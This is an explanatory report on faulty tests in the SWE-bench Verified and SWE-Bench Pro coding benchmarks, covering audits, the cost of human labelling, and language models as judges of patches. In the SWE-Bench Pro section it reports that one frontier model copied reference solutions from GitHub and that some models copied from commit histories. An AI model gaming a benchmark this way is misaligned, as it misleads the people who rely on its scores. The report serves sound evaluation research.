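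The same 82 faulty tasks could account for a larger share of failures when a model scores higher. GPT-4o scored 33.2% and failed 334 tasks, so they could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, so they could account for most of its failures.

Faulty tests can also favor a model trained on the original fix, because it can meet requirements that an equally skilled programmer would have to guess. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce a reference patch or exact details of some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of those 31 tasks requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

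### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are longer and come with written requirements. The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI withdrew it in July 2026 after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five trained engineers reviewed each one, forming their own judgment before seeing the automatic analysis. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final ruling. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), and the researcher judged 200 broken (27.4%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. None of these figures includes faults in the 445 tasks the filter passed.

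The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the tasks that the engineers labelled broken. If correct solutions always failed on those tasks, which make up 34.1% of the benchmark, no model could honestly score more than 65.9%. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, which make a task easier. Counting those tasks as passable raises the limit only to 75.3%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite tests or descriptions that the engineers considered unfair.

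A model that passes a task may have guessed the expected details or looked them up. SWE-Bench Pro's developers found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. The model solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied from the projects' commit histories.

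The makers' reply came in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and withdrew 89. This total of 480, or 66%, is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of these tasks had faults in the grading software or environment. Three of their categories roughly match OpenAI's:

- tests that require something the instruction never states (141 tasks);
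- instructions that contradict the tests (15);
- tests that miss part of the change (34).

These total 190 tasks, or 26%. A benchmark's makers have little reason to exaggerate its faults, so their count supports OpenAI's conclusion.

Their repair method also checked whether each correction was sufficient, which the 2024 campaign did not do. After one engineer had edited an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The decision was therefore based on the test results of a real solution rather than an opinion about hypothetical ones.

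### Why three raters missed what six found

The number of reviewers explains part of the difference. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 66% with three reviewers and 88% with six. OpenAI's later reviewers could therefore have found more faults without being individually better at finding them.

But the 2024 raters must have individually missed many faulty tasks or shared some blind spots. Suppose all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they removed were faulty. Adding the 82 faulty tasks that survived gives about 1,242, of which all three raters missed 6.6%. If their misses were independent, each rater must have overlooked about 40% of the faulty tasks, since 0.4³ is 6.4%, and even more if some of the removed tasks were sound. The individual rate could be lower if the raters shared blind spots, and their repeated approval of exact error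 messages suggests that they did.

The raters also had to imagine the other solutions they were judging. They saw only the reference patch, which passes the tests by design, and not models' failed attempts. It is hard to look at a working function called `get_annotation` and think of all the other ways to organise the code. A failed patch that solves the problem differently makes the fault in the tests obvious.

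Dan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. In one audit, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch. In another, a language model examined failed attempts by four agents. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents followed the instruction to use its folder's name and returned `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues conclude that certain faults stay hidden until a strong agent's sensible answer fails the tests.

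Lack of experience with the codebases is a weaker explanation. The 2024 raters were not necessarily experts in the projects, though OpenAI gave them time to study the code, and OpenAI does not describe its later reviewers as experts either. Knowing a codebase can even make this kind of fault harder to see. In a case from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, human annotators objected to a Django test that required an exact warning message, because the task did not state the message. Two coding agents explored Django's code, found other tests that require exact warning messages, and concluded that the requirement was fair.

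Finally, the two groups may have applied different standards. Under the 2024 rubric, a task passed if its tests would reject only "unusual" solutions. A rater who thought most programmers would write something close to the reference patch could give a score of 1 in good faith. The first raters may have understood some of the tasks faulted in the later audit and simply judged them more leniently.

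### Were the later reviewers primed to find faults?

The later reviewers may instead have found too many faults. OpenAI showed them only tasks that a model had often failed or a filter had flagged, and people who expect faults may see them in doubtful cases. OpenAI does not report secretly adding control tasks, such as ones that nearly every model solves, to either audit. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, "not broken" was not the most common human label for any of the 286 tasks. The researcher who ruled on the agents' findings judged 86 of those tasks not broken, so the engineers may have been too quick to object.

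Reviewers who know that a task has been flagged can still reject the flag. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers examine 200 flagged tasks, and the engineers rejected the flag in 45 cases. However, 26 of the 45 rejected flags claimed that the instruction revealed the solution. The engineers rejected claims of unfair tests less often.

A better test is to check every task without showing the reviewer which ones models failed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) did this with two language models as judges. Each judge saw only the task description and the tests, and assessed whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. The paper counted tests as overspecified, meaning they require more than the task states, only if both judges labelled them that way.

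They measured the judges' accuracy on 206 tasks with known labels, which they had not used to develop the prompt. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had found overspecified. They wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks that three raters had approved and at least 90% of leading agents had solved. Across the whole of both benchmarks, they flagged rates similar to or higher than OpenAI's:

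| Benchmark | Reviewer | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Brand and Denain | 40 that leading submissions failed | 14 | 5% to 10%, extrapolated |
| Verified | OpenAI's engineers | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |
| Pro | OpenAI's engineers | 286 that a filter flagged | 249 | 34% |
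| Pro | OpenAI's agents and researcher | The same 286 | 200 | 27% |
| Pro | Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 190 | 26% |
| Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | 258 | 35% |

Correcting for label errors lowers the 23% only slightly, to 22.5%. But the judges' error rates come from clear cases, whereas the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are by definition ones that three people let through, so the judges may miss more of them. Their prompt is also stricter than the 2024 rubric. Under it, they flag a task if they can describe one reasonable solution that fails, even if most developers would write something else. Of the 117 tasks they flagged, they rated only 39 as significantly overspecified and the other 78 as mildly so.

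The judges never saw the agents' results, yet they flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. Priming therefore cannot explain most of the faults, though it may have inflated OpenAI's figures. Even if a quarter of the 82 faults were flagged by mistake, about 12% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty, which is more than Brand and Denain's upper estimate.

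Reviewers can object to similar numbers of tasks but disagree about which ones. *PAIChecker* (2026) presents a tool that looks for mismatches between an issue and the change linked to it. On 644 tasks, it flagged 281, while SPICE, a tool that applies the criteria of SWE-bench Verified, flagged 143. The two tools had only 78 flagged tasks in common, compared with the 62 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.10. They disagree partly because they look for different faults. Nobody can make the same comparison between OpenAI's engineers and the judges because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits but not the labels for each task. Others were able to find mistakes in its 2024 labels because OpenAI had released them.

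### What happens when the tests are loosened

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the judges' opinions by running code. They collected 2,186 patches for 108 of the flagged Verified tasks, all of which had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. A language model then loosened the test requirements that the issue left open. The original code still had to fail each loosened set of tests, and the reference patch and any patches that had passed before still had to pass. Under the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed.

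In one of these tasks, the issue is a request for pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory. It refers to a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the cache directory instead. All 30 submissions failed the original test, including one that used the location named in the issue, and all 30 passed the loosened version. Three raters had accepted this task in 2024.

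Loosening tests lets more patches through even when the original tests were fair, so the 61% should be compared with a baseline. Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. Some of the patches behind the 61% may be wrong in the same way. For instance, the new pylint test would also accept a patch that uses a temporary folder, which the issue gives no reason to use.

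When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged and did not see the judges' explanations, it changed none of the 79 unflagged tasks. It loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the failed patches then passed. The match between its changes and the flags is not fully independent evidence, because the same model had been one of the two judges.

Dan and colleagues took the opposite approach. They added the missing requirement to each task's instruction and left the hidden tests unchanged. They repaired 27 tasks this way, including 18 that no agent configuration they tried had solved. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. This result is hard to explain if the agents had failed only because they couldn't write the code, although more detailed instructions make any task easier.

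If every rescued patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. One of the two leaders would rise from 79.2% to 87.4%. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. Yu and colleagues found that weak tests make scores too high. Neither team applied both corrections, so it is unclear how far they would cancel out or which agent would then come first.

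## What does hand-checking cost?

Raters in published studies took from about two minutes to an hour per label. At those speeds, one person would need from two working days to ten weeks to label 400 edits. The published dollar figures are less certain than the times, because they multiply hours by an assumed wage.

### From two minutes to an hour

Le and colleagues recruited 35 developers who each agreed to spend up to an hour on the task. Five labels on each of 189 patches makes 945 labels in at most 35 hours. That is at most 2.2 minutes per label, including the time the developers spent reading a tutorial. If the paper's other count of 750 labels is right, the maximum is 2.8 minutes.

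People take much longer to decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Straubinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In one, Schuler and Zeller needed 15 minutes per mutant. In the other, Yao and colleagues spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants, which is roughly 45 minutes each at about 155 working hours a month.

The slowest raters judged the work of AI agents. For *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) had three full-time annotators check an automatic judge's verdicts on 946 attempts at software tasks. Each annotator averaged one attempt an hour, which comes to about eight weeks of work for all three.

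Two other figures come from related kinds of labelling. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) reports that experts who must justify their decisions carefully can produce 10 to 20 labels an hour. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) applied OpenAI's rubric for SWE-bench Verified to 840 new tasks, with two people reading each task. The readings took 882 hours in total, or about 32 minutes each.

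| Source of the figure | What the rater judged | Minutes per label |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | A small patch against a reference patch | about 2 |
| *Streamlining Software Reviews* | Software engineering examples, with justification | 3 to 6 |
| Schuler and Zeller | A mutant | 15 |
| Oliva and colleagues | A task's issue text and tests | 32 |
| Yao and colleagues | A mutant | about 45 |
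| Guan and colleagues | An agent's attempt at a task | about 60 |

Part of the spread comes from what counts as a label. Le's developers answered one question about a short patch, with the reference patch and the output of the failing tests on the same page. Guan's annotators gave six separate scores for each of 489 of the 946 attempts, covering how the agent had set up the software, changed the code and written tests. They took about ten minutes per score.

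Edit size can't fully explain the difference in checking time, because mutants are usually smaller than patches. Most of the patches in Le's study were wrong, and a rater can stop checking a wrong patch at the first real difference. People usually read a mutant only after the tests have failed to expose it, so the easy cases are already gone. Le's developers had also promised only an hour for 27 patches, so two minutes per patch may be the time they had rather than the time they needed. Their fairly high agreement doesn't prove that two minutes was enough.

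Oliva's raters also often needed up to two hours to get to know a new project. Two hours of preparation adds 24 minutes per edit if a rater labels five edits from the project, but only 2.4 minutes if they label 50. Sampling from a few projects therefore takes much less time than sampling from many, though the results generalize less well to other code.

Running the code presumably adds time as well. Guan's annotators consulted the issue, both patches and logs from running the agent's code. But neither Guan's team nor Le's compared raters who ran the code with raters who only read it, so the added time is unknown.

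### What the SPICE estimate assumes

Raters' pay is hard to find. METR paid its four maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers rated highly, according to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Guan and colleagues say only that they followed local labour regulations. OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified gives neither pay nor hours for the 5,097 readings (1,699 tasks with three raters each).

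The best-known dollar figure is the estimate by Oliva and colleagues that labelling 1,000 SWE-bench tasks by hand costs about $100,000, compared with $5.10 for their automatic tool, SPICE. These are labels for tasks, not for edits. The manual figure is a multiplication:

1,000 tasks × 4 people × 20 minutes × $75 an hour = $100,000.

Varying the time and the wage by 10% gives their range of $81,000 to $121,000. Each of the inputs is open to question:

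- **Time.** Oliva and colleagues attribute the 20 minutes to OpenAI's announcement, but it contains no such figure, and neither do OpenAI's instructions to the raters. Their own raters took 32 minutes.
- **People.** They count three raters and a moderator, but OpenAI's rule of removing a task after any one serious objection needs no moderator.
- **Wage.** The $75 is a typical rate for senior freelance engineers. The rates they cite run from $45 to $150.

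With three people and the 32 minutes that Oliva's team measured, hand-checking costs about $118,000 at $75 an hour, and from $71,000 to $236,000 across the cited wages. The central estimate is reasonable, but the stated range is much too narrow.

The cost figure for automatic labelling is less reliable. The paper reports that SPICE reads a median of 75,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) to judge one task's tests, but its price table assumes only 9,486 for the tests and issue text together. That is exactly three times 3,162, the paper's count for issue texts alone, so the table probably leaves out most of what the model reads. A later passage puts the cost at $0.51 per task, or $510 per 1,000. At that price the tool would still be about 200 times cheaper than people, but Oliva and colleagues advise having people review its labels for tests, which would reduce the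 saving.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a later paper, repeats these numbers as if they had been measured together, stating that labeling a task costs about $100 and takes 1.05 person-hours. The 1.05 hours come from Oliva's campaign, which used two raters per task, while the $100 would pay a hypothetical panel of four for 1.33 hours.

For SWE-bench Verified, 5,097 readings at 20 minutes each would take 1,699 hours and cost about $127,000 at $75 an hour. At the pace of Oliva's raters, they would take nearly 2,700 hours and cost about $200,000. Divided among 93 developers, the readings average 55 each.

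The assumed wage can affect the cost as much as the time does. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of labelling records of AI agents' actions in TRAIL, an earlier collection. Each record took 115 minutes, with 35 minutes for one person to read it and 20 minutes for each of four rounds of checks. That costs $38 per record at the paper's assumed wage of $20 an hour, but would cost $144 at Oliva's $75.

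### How many edits are enough?

Suppose raters label a random sample of *n* edits and find a share *p* of them correct. The 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

on either side. If 80% of the edits are correct, this gives 7.8 percentage points for 100 edits and 3.9 points for 400. Halving the interval always takes four times as many edits. The table shows the hours for one rater per edit at three of the measured speeds:

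| Edits | Margin at 80% correct | 2.2 minutes each | 15 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 4 hours | 25 hours | 100 hours |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 15 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | 59 hours | 400 hours | 1,600 hours |

Checking 400 edits at 15 minutes each and $75 an hour costs $7,500. Comparing two tools on 400 separate edits each costs $15,000, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5.5 percentage points. A study of that size could therefore fail to distinguish a tool that scores 80% from one that scores 84%.

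These margins cover only the luck of the draw and assume that every label is right.

### One rater or three?

With 300 labels, a study can have one rater check each of 300 edits or three raters check each of 100. The larger sample reduces random error, while a vote among three raters can remove some of their mistakes.

Suppose that 80% of the edits are truly correct and that each rater mislabels 10% of the correct edits and 10% of the incorrect ones. A single rater would accept 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% on average, six points too few. The standard error from sampling 300 edits is 2.5 points, so the typical total error is √(6² + 2.5²) = 6.5 points. The same calculation for three raters depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

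| Raters' mistakes | Typical error: 300 edits, one rater | Typical error: 100 edits, three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Half on edits that fool everyone | 6.5 points | 5.5 points |
| All on the same edits | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |

Three raters per edit are the better choice here unless they share nearly all their mistakes, in which case two thirds of the labels add almost nothing. If the raters' mistakes are independent, one rater per edit is better below a total of about 95 labels, because random error then outweighs the raters' mistakes. If half the mistakes are shared, one rater is better below about 145 labels.

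For ranking two tools, though, labelling more edits is better than having several raters check each one, provided that neither tool's mistakes are harder to spot. Rater mistakes don't change the tools' order if they occur at the same rates for both. With 300 labels per tool, one rater on each of 300 edits can detect a true gap of about 9 points, whereas three raters on each of 100 edits need a gap of about 12, even if their mistakes are independent.

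Three raters per edit make more sense when the individual labels will serve as ground truth for an automatic checker, because labeling more edits does not make any single label more accurate.

### What researchers cut

The simplest way to reduce the work is to label a small sample. Le and colleagues started with 289 patches but dropped 100 at random because only 35 developers were available. According to *Streamlining Software Reviews*, experts can often spare just a few hours a month. At 10 to 20 labels an hour, three hours of work produces 30 to 60 labels, which leaves a margin of error of at least ten percentage points.

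Researchers also save money by doing the rating themselves. Four of Oliva's seven raters were authors, and authors labelled patches in several of the repair studies. They know the rubric and don't need to be recruited, but they share assumptions about what the study should find. All seven of Oliva's raters reported burnout after seven weeks, and the team judged that adding a moderator to settle disagreements would have raised the effort by another 25%.

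Short reading times probably reduce accuracy most on difficult edits. In Le's study, developers spent longer on the patches where their majority verdict differed from the tool authors' label. If raters have to hurry to finish within a fixed hour, they lose time on the cases where a second opinion matters most.

Reviewers have to check each new model's edits, because labels on one model's edits do not apply to another's. Guan and colleagues had six models each attempt 489 tasks from start to finish, for a total of 2,934 attempts. People checked one attempt per task. At the same pace of one hour per attempt, checking the rest would have taken another 2,445 hours, and each new model would add 489 hours.

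Labels for tasks last longer, since every model is given the same issue and tests. But SWE-bench Verified needed a second review, which OpenAI reported 18 months after the first.

### Spending human time where it counts

Tests can remove many wrong edits before anyone reads them. Le and colleagues recommend running test generators first and judging only the remaining patches by hand. In their study, this would have removed 51 of the 189 patches and saved 255 labels, or about nine hours of the developers' time. The generators could run for up to three hours per patch, but computer time is cheap. Someone still has to check the failing inputs, and researchers must include the rejected patches in the total when they calculate a success rate.

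Better tests can also be reused to grade the next model's patches for almost nothing. Yu and colleagues' method costs about $2.50 and takes 18.5 minutes of computing per task, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It strengthened the tests for 251 tasks, at about $5 each. The earlier tool UTBoost costs less per task ($1.60) but strengthened the tests for only ten, at $80 each. The new tests from Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 patches, at less than 60 cents per rejection, excluding the cost of the people who inspected the tests.

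A third rater only needs to read the edits on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. If two raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of edits, they disagree on 18% of them. Each edit then needs an average of 2.18 labels instead of three, so 300 labels cover about 137 edits instead of 100.

Researchers can save more work by having people read mainly the cases where two automatic checks disagree, but people also need to read a sample of the cases where the checks agree, to find out whether both make the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues had people examine 371 results on which their judge and the usual test scripts disagreed, and 86 on which the two agreed. The annotators upheld the shared verdict in 85 of the 86. With a sample of this size, the true error rate among agreed cases could still be as high as 6%.

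The same study saved time by measuring its annotators' reliability on a sample. A second researcher rechecked 48 of the 946 cases without seeing the first labels and found one discrepancy. At an hour per case, this took about 48 hours, while rechecking every case would have taken 946. The result is compatible with a true discrepancy rate of up to 11%, which may be precise enough for estimating a success rate but not for finding rare breakages.

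Studies can save work by sharing labels. OpenAI's 5,097 readings later supplied the human labels for testing SPICE. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also used them to test its tool and only had to clean them first. Le and colleagues propose competitions in which software companies would contribute bugs they have already fixed and judge the patches that repair tools produce for them. The companies' developers would know the code, so they would need much less time to prepare, and no single research group would have to find another 35 volunteers.

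## Can language models do part of the labelling?

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested whether a language model could replace one human rater. They gave six models ten labelling tasks that people had already done, with much the same instructions and a few worked examples. In one task, which is close to checking an edit, the rater reads a code change and decides whether it resolves a warning from a static analyser, a tool that looks for likely bugs without running the program.

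The models did badly on this task. The two people who had labelled the changes agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.80, but their agreement with the three best models averaged only 0.15. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than a simulated rater that picked labels at random. On other tasks the models came close to people. When the question was whether two functions have the same goal, people agreed with each other at 0.83 and with the models at 0.77.

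Ahmed and colleagues propose a rule for telling such tasks apart before anyone pays for human labels. Several strong models label every item, and the researchers calculate the alpha between them. If it is above 0.5, a model may replace one human rater on every item. Otherwise, it may replace one only on the items where it is most confident. On the static-analysis task, the alpha between the models was 0.12, so the rule correctly counts against using them there.

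The rule rests on a correlation of 0.65 across only ten tasks, and models, like human raters, can agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. When models rated whether two code comments were similar, their alpha with each other was 0.68, well above the threshold, but their agreement with people was only 0.44, compared with 0.64 between people. Ahmed and colleagues do not recommend replacing every rater. They also warn that using more than one model per item can inflate the agreement score, because models agree with each other more than people do.

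### What later studies found

The models from 2024 are long superseded, so their failure on the static-analysis task is weak evidence about current ones. Later studies have tested newer models as labellers on other material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies from outside software and found that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

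The results for software are less favourable. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change. Earlier studies had scored models against the median of several people's ratings, but had scored people against each other. That comparison favours the model, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other raters:

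| Rating of commit messages | One person against the others | GPT-4 | The three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well it describes the change | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.64 |

None of the newer models beat the best judge from the original studies in more than four of nine such comparisons. Models sometimes appeared to outperform people on the items that people disagreed about most. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, that person appeared to outperform the others by a similar margin. If researchers pick items because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will appear worse than any other rater, human or model.

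These ratings show that a newer model is not automatically a better substitute for a human rater. They measure quality, which may have no single right answer, so they don't show how well models recognise an edit that breaks a program. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) says that the alternative annotator test, a later rule for replacing people with models, requires at least three human annotators. The static-analysis data would not qualify because it has only two.

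### Google's judge with a corrected rubric

Shi and colleagues found that human raters agreed much more once they shared a rubric, and they also gave rubrics to a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric for each bug, one engineer corrects it and a second confirms the corrections. The model then reads each patch with the bug report and the corrected rubric, and labels the patch valid or invalid. The engineers check the rubric only once per bug, regardless of how many patches the model labels.

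Of the 50 draft rubrics, 44 needed changes, mostly deletions. In 31 drafts, the engineers removed requirements that a correct fix did not need to meet, such as extra tests or comments. The median correction was 14% of the draft's length. Correcting a draft therefore probably takes less work than writing a rubric from scratch, though Shi and colleagues have not yet measured the time.

The judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the three raters were unanimous, and 0.57 on all 115. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches, but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones. Of those 22, 14 were patches the raters had disagreed on, so the judge accepted 56% of the disputed invalid patches and 17% of the undisputed ones. The judge is a poor tie-breaker for human raters, because it matched the consensus on 19 of the 34 disputed patches, whereas labelling them all invalid would have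 matched it on 25.

The model is more useful as a first filter. It rejected 52 patches, and its verdict matched the consensus on 49 of them. If people skipped all 52 and read only the other 63, they would have 45% less to read but would lose three valid patches.

Shi and colleagues also tried the judge with less help:

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 undisputed patches | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
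|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93% | 65% |
| Unedited rubric | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66% | 60% |
| Unedited rubric without a template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82% | 51% |
| Reference patch alone | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84% | 56% |

The judge rejected a third of the valid patches when it used the unedited rubrics, largely because they required patches to match details of the reference patch. When it had only the reference patch, the judge was more lenient, and 44% of the patches it accepted were invalid.

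The comparison favours the corrected rubrics, however, because the human raters had used the same ones. Kappa may be higher partly because the judge and the raters were following the same instructions. If a rubric contains a mistaken requirement, both will reject good patches, and their agreement will raise the judge's score.

### Current models on patches that pass the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested much newer models on harder cases. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check code before it goes in. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The reference labels, which came mostly from the strengthened SWE-ABS tests, classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could run code and write their own tests,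 but could not see the reference patch or go online. Shen and colleagues varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers:

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 | 2.3 cents |
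| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If about 17% of incoming patches are wrong, as SWE-ABS suggests for Django, 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort would be correct, compared with 83% of all incoming patches.

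Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Shen and colleagues used a model to judge whether the issue requires what each failed test checks. The result was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had failed no test, so the model did not assess them. No person has confirmed these results, but they point to the same problem as the Django password case, in which a stronger test required something the issue did not mention.

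Opus had also memorised many of the official fixes. Given only the issue text, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the issue did not contain. In reviews where it appeared to draw on this memory, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 in the others. Those 48 patches may have been harder to judge, but results from well-known projects may still be a poor guide to how a model reviews code that was not in its training data.

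Other tests found the opposite weakness, with models rejecting correct code. In a hardware benchmark that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises, twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

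One set of tests had already removed the obvious failures from the patches in the Django study, which probably explains part of the difference. A judge's error rates are therefore of little use unless researchers measure them on the kind of edit they want to label. Wu and colleagues report a similar problem with older automatic checkers. When other researchers tried nine of them on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool, the checkers based on textual similarity or machine learning became less accurate.

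A model can agree with human reviewers on most refactorings because the test is very easy. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models 146 pairs of original and refactored code and asked which version was better. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human reviewers on 91.8% of pairs and LLaMA 4 Scout on 82.9%. But the human answer was "refactored" for every pair, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but its counts give about 0.09. The tests of GPT models on known refactoring bugs asked whether the code's behaviour had changed, whereas this study asked only which version was better.

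### A judge can lose points for being right

Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by measuring how often its labels agree with human ones. This is circular if the human labels contain errors and the judge is meant to replace the people who made them. Suppose raters mislabel 10 of 100 edits. A judge that labels every edit correctly would score 90%, while one that makes the same ten mistakes as the raters would score 100%. Training the judge or changing its prompt to raise this score would teach it to repeat the raters' mistakes.

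The Django study shows how much a model's score depends on the reference labels. After the models had finished, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Opus at high effort had agreed with 52 of the original labels and agreed with 63 of the corrected ones, so every change went in its favour. Language-model agents had applied the rules, and the researchers, who checked the results, already knew how the models had voted. Opus may have been right and the tests wrong, or the corrections may reflect a view of the issues that the agents shared with Opus.

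Finding out who is right means re-examining the disagreements with better evidence. If the dispute is about behaviour, whichever side says the edit breaks something should supply a legitimate input that shows the fault when the code runs. If neither side can produce one, a fresh rater should judge the edit without seeing either label or knowing which came from the model. This is weaker evidence than a failing input, because the fresh rater may miss the same things as the first raters.

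Rechecking only the edits on which the judge and the human raters disagree overstates the judge's accuracy. Suppose ten of 100 human labels are wrong, and the judge labels each edit by tossing a coin. It will agree with about 50 of the human labels, including about five of the wrong ones. The recheck corrects the other five wrong labels, which raises the judge's score to about 55%. The judge is right only half the time, but the five edits that it and the raters both got wrong are never rechecked, so they still count as correct.

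*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses this shortcut. Its judge agreed with an automatic comparison against the reference answers in 97.9% of 128,613 cases. A person checked 150 of the disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3% of them. The paper concludes that the judge is at least 99.8% accurate, which assumes that the judge and the automatic comparison are never both wrong on the same case.

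Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by rechecking every label, but it is enough to recheck the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose a judge and the human raters agree on 900 of 1,000 edits. The researchers recheck all 100 disagreements and find the judge right in 40 and the raters right in the other 60. They also recheck a random 100 of the agreements and find both wrong in three, which suggests about 27 shared errors among the 900. The judge is then right on about 873 + 40 = 913 edits and the raters on about 873 + 60 = 933. If the researchers had not rechecked any agreements, they would have overestimated the accuracy of both by about 2.7 percentage points.

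### Approving a suggested label

People can label faster if a model suggests an answer and they only approve or change it. The risk is anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, but left open whether experts resist it better. Professional developers may anchor too. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, those who started from ChatGPT's code reviews kept 89% of the issues it had raised.

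Anchoring could affect a planned check of code edits, described in November 2026. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures unnecessary changes by undoing one block of a patch at a time and rerunning the tests. If the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded. To find out whether people would agree, the researchers selected 80 blocks, half of them needed according to the tests and half not. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra first label each block as required, over-editing or unsure. Each researcher then approves or overrides the label, gives a reason for every override, and decides alone where the models disagree. The models have produced their labels, but the researchers have not yet reviewed them.

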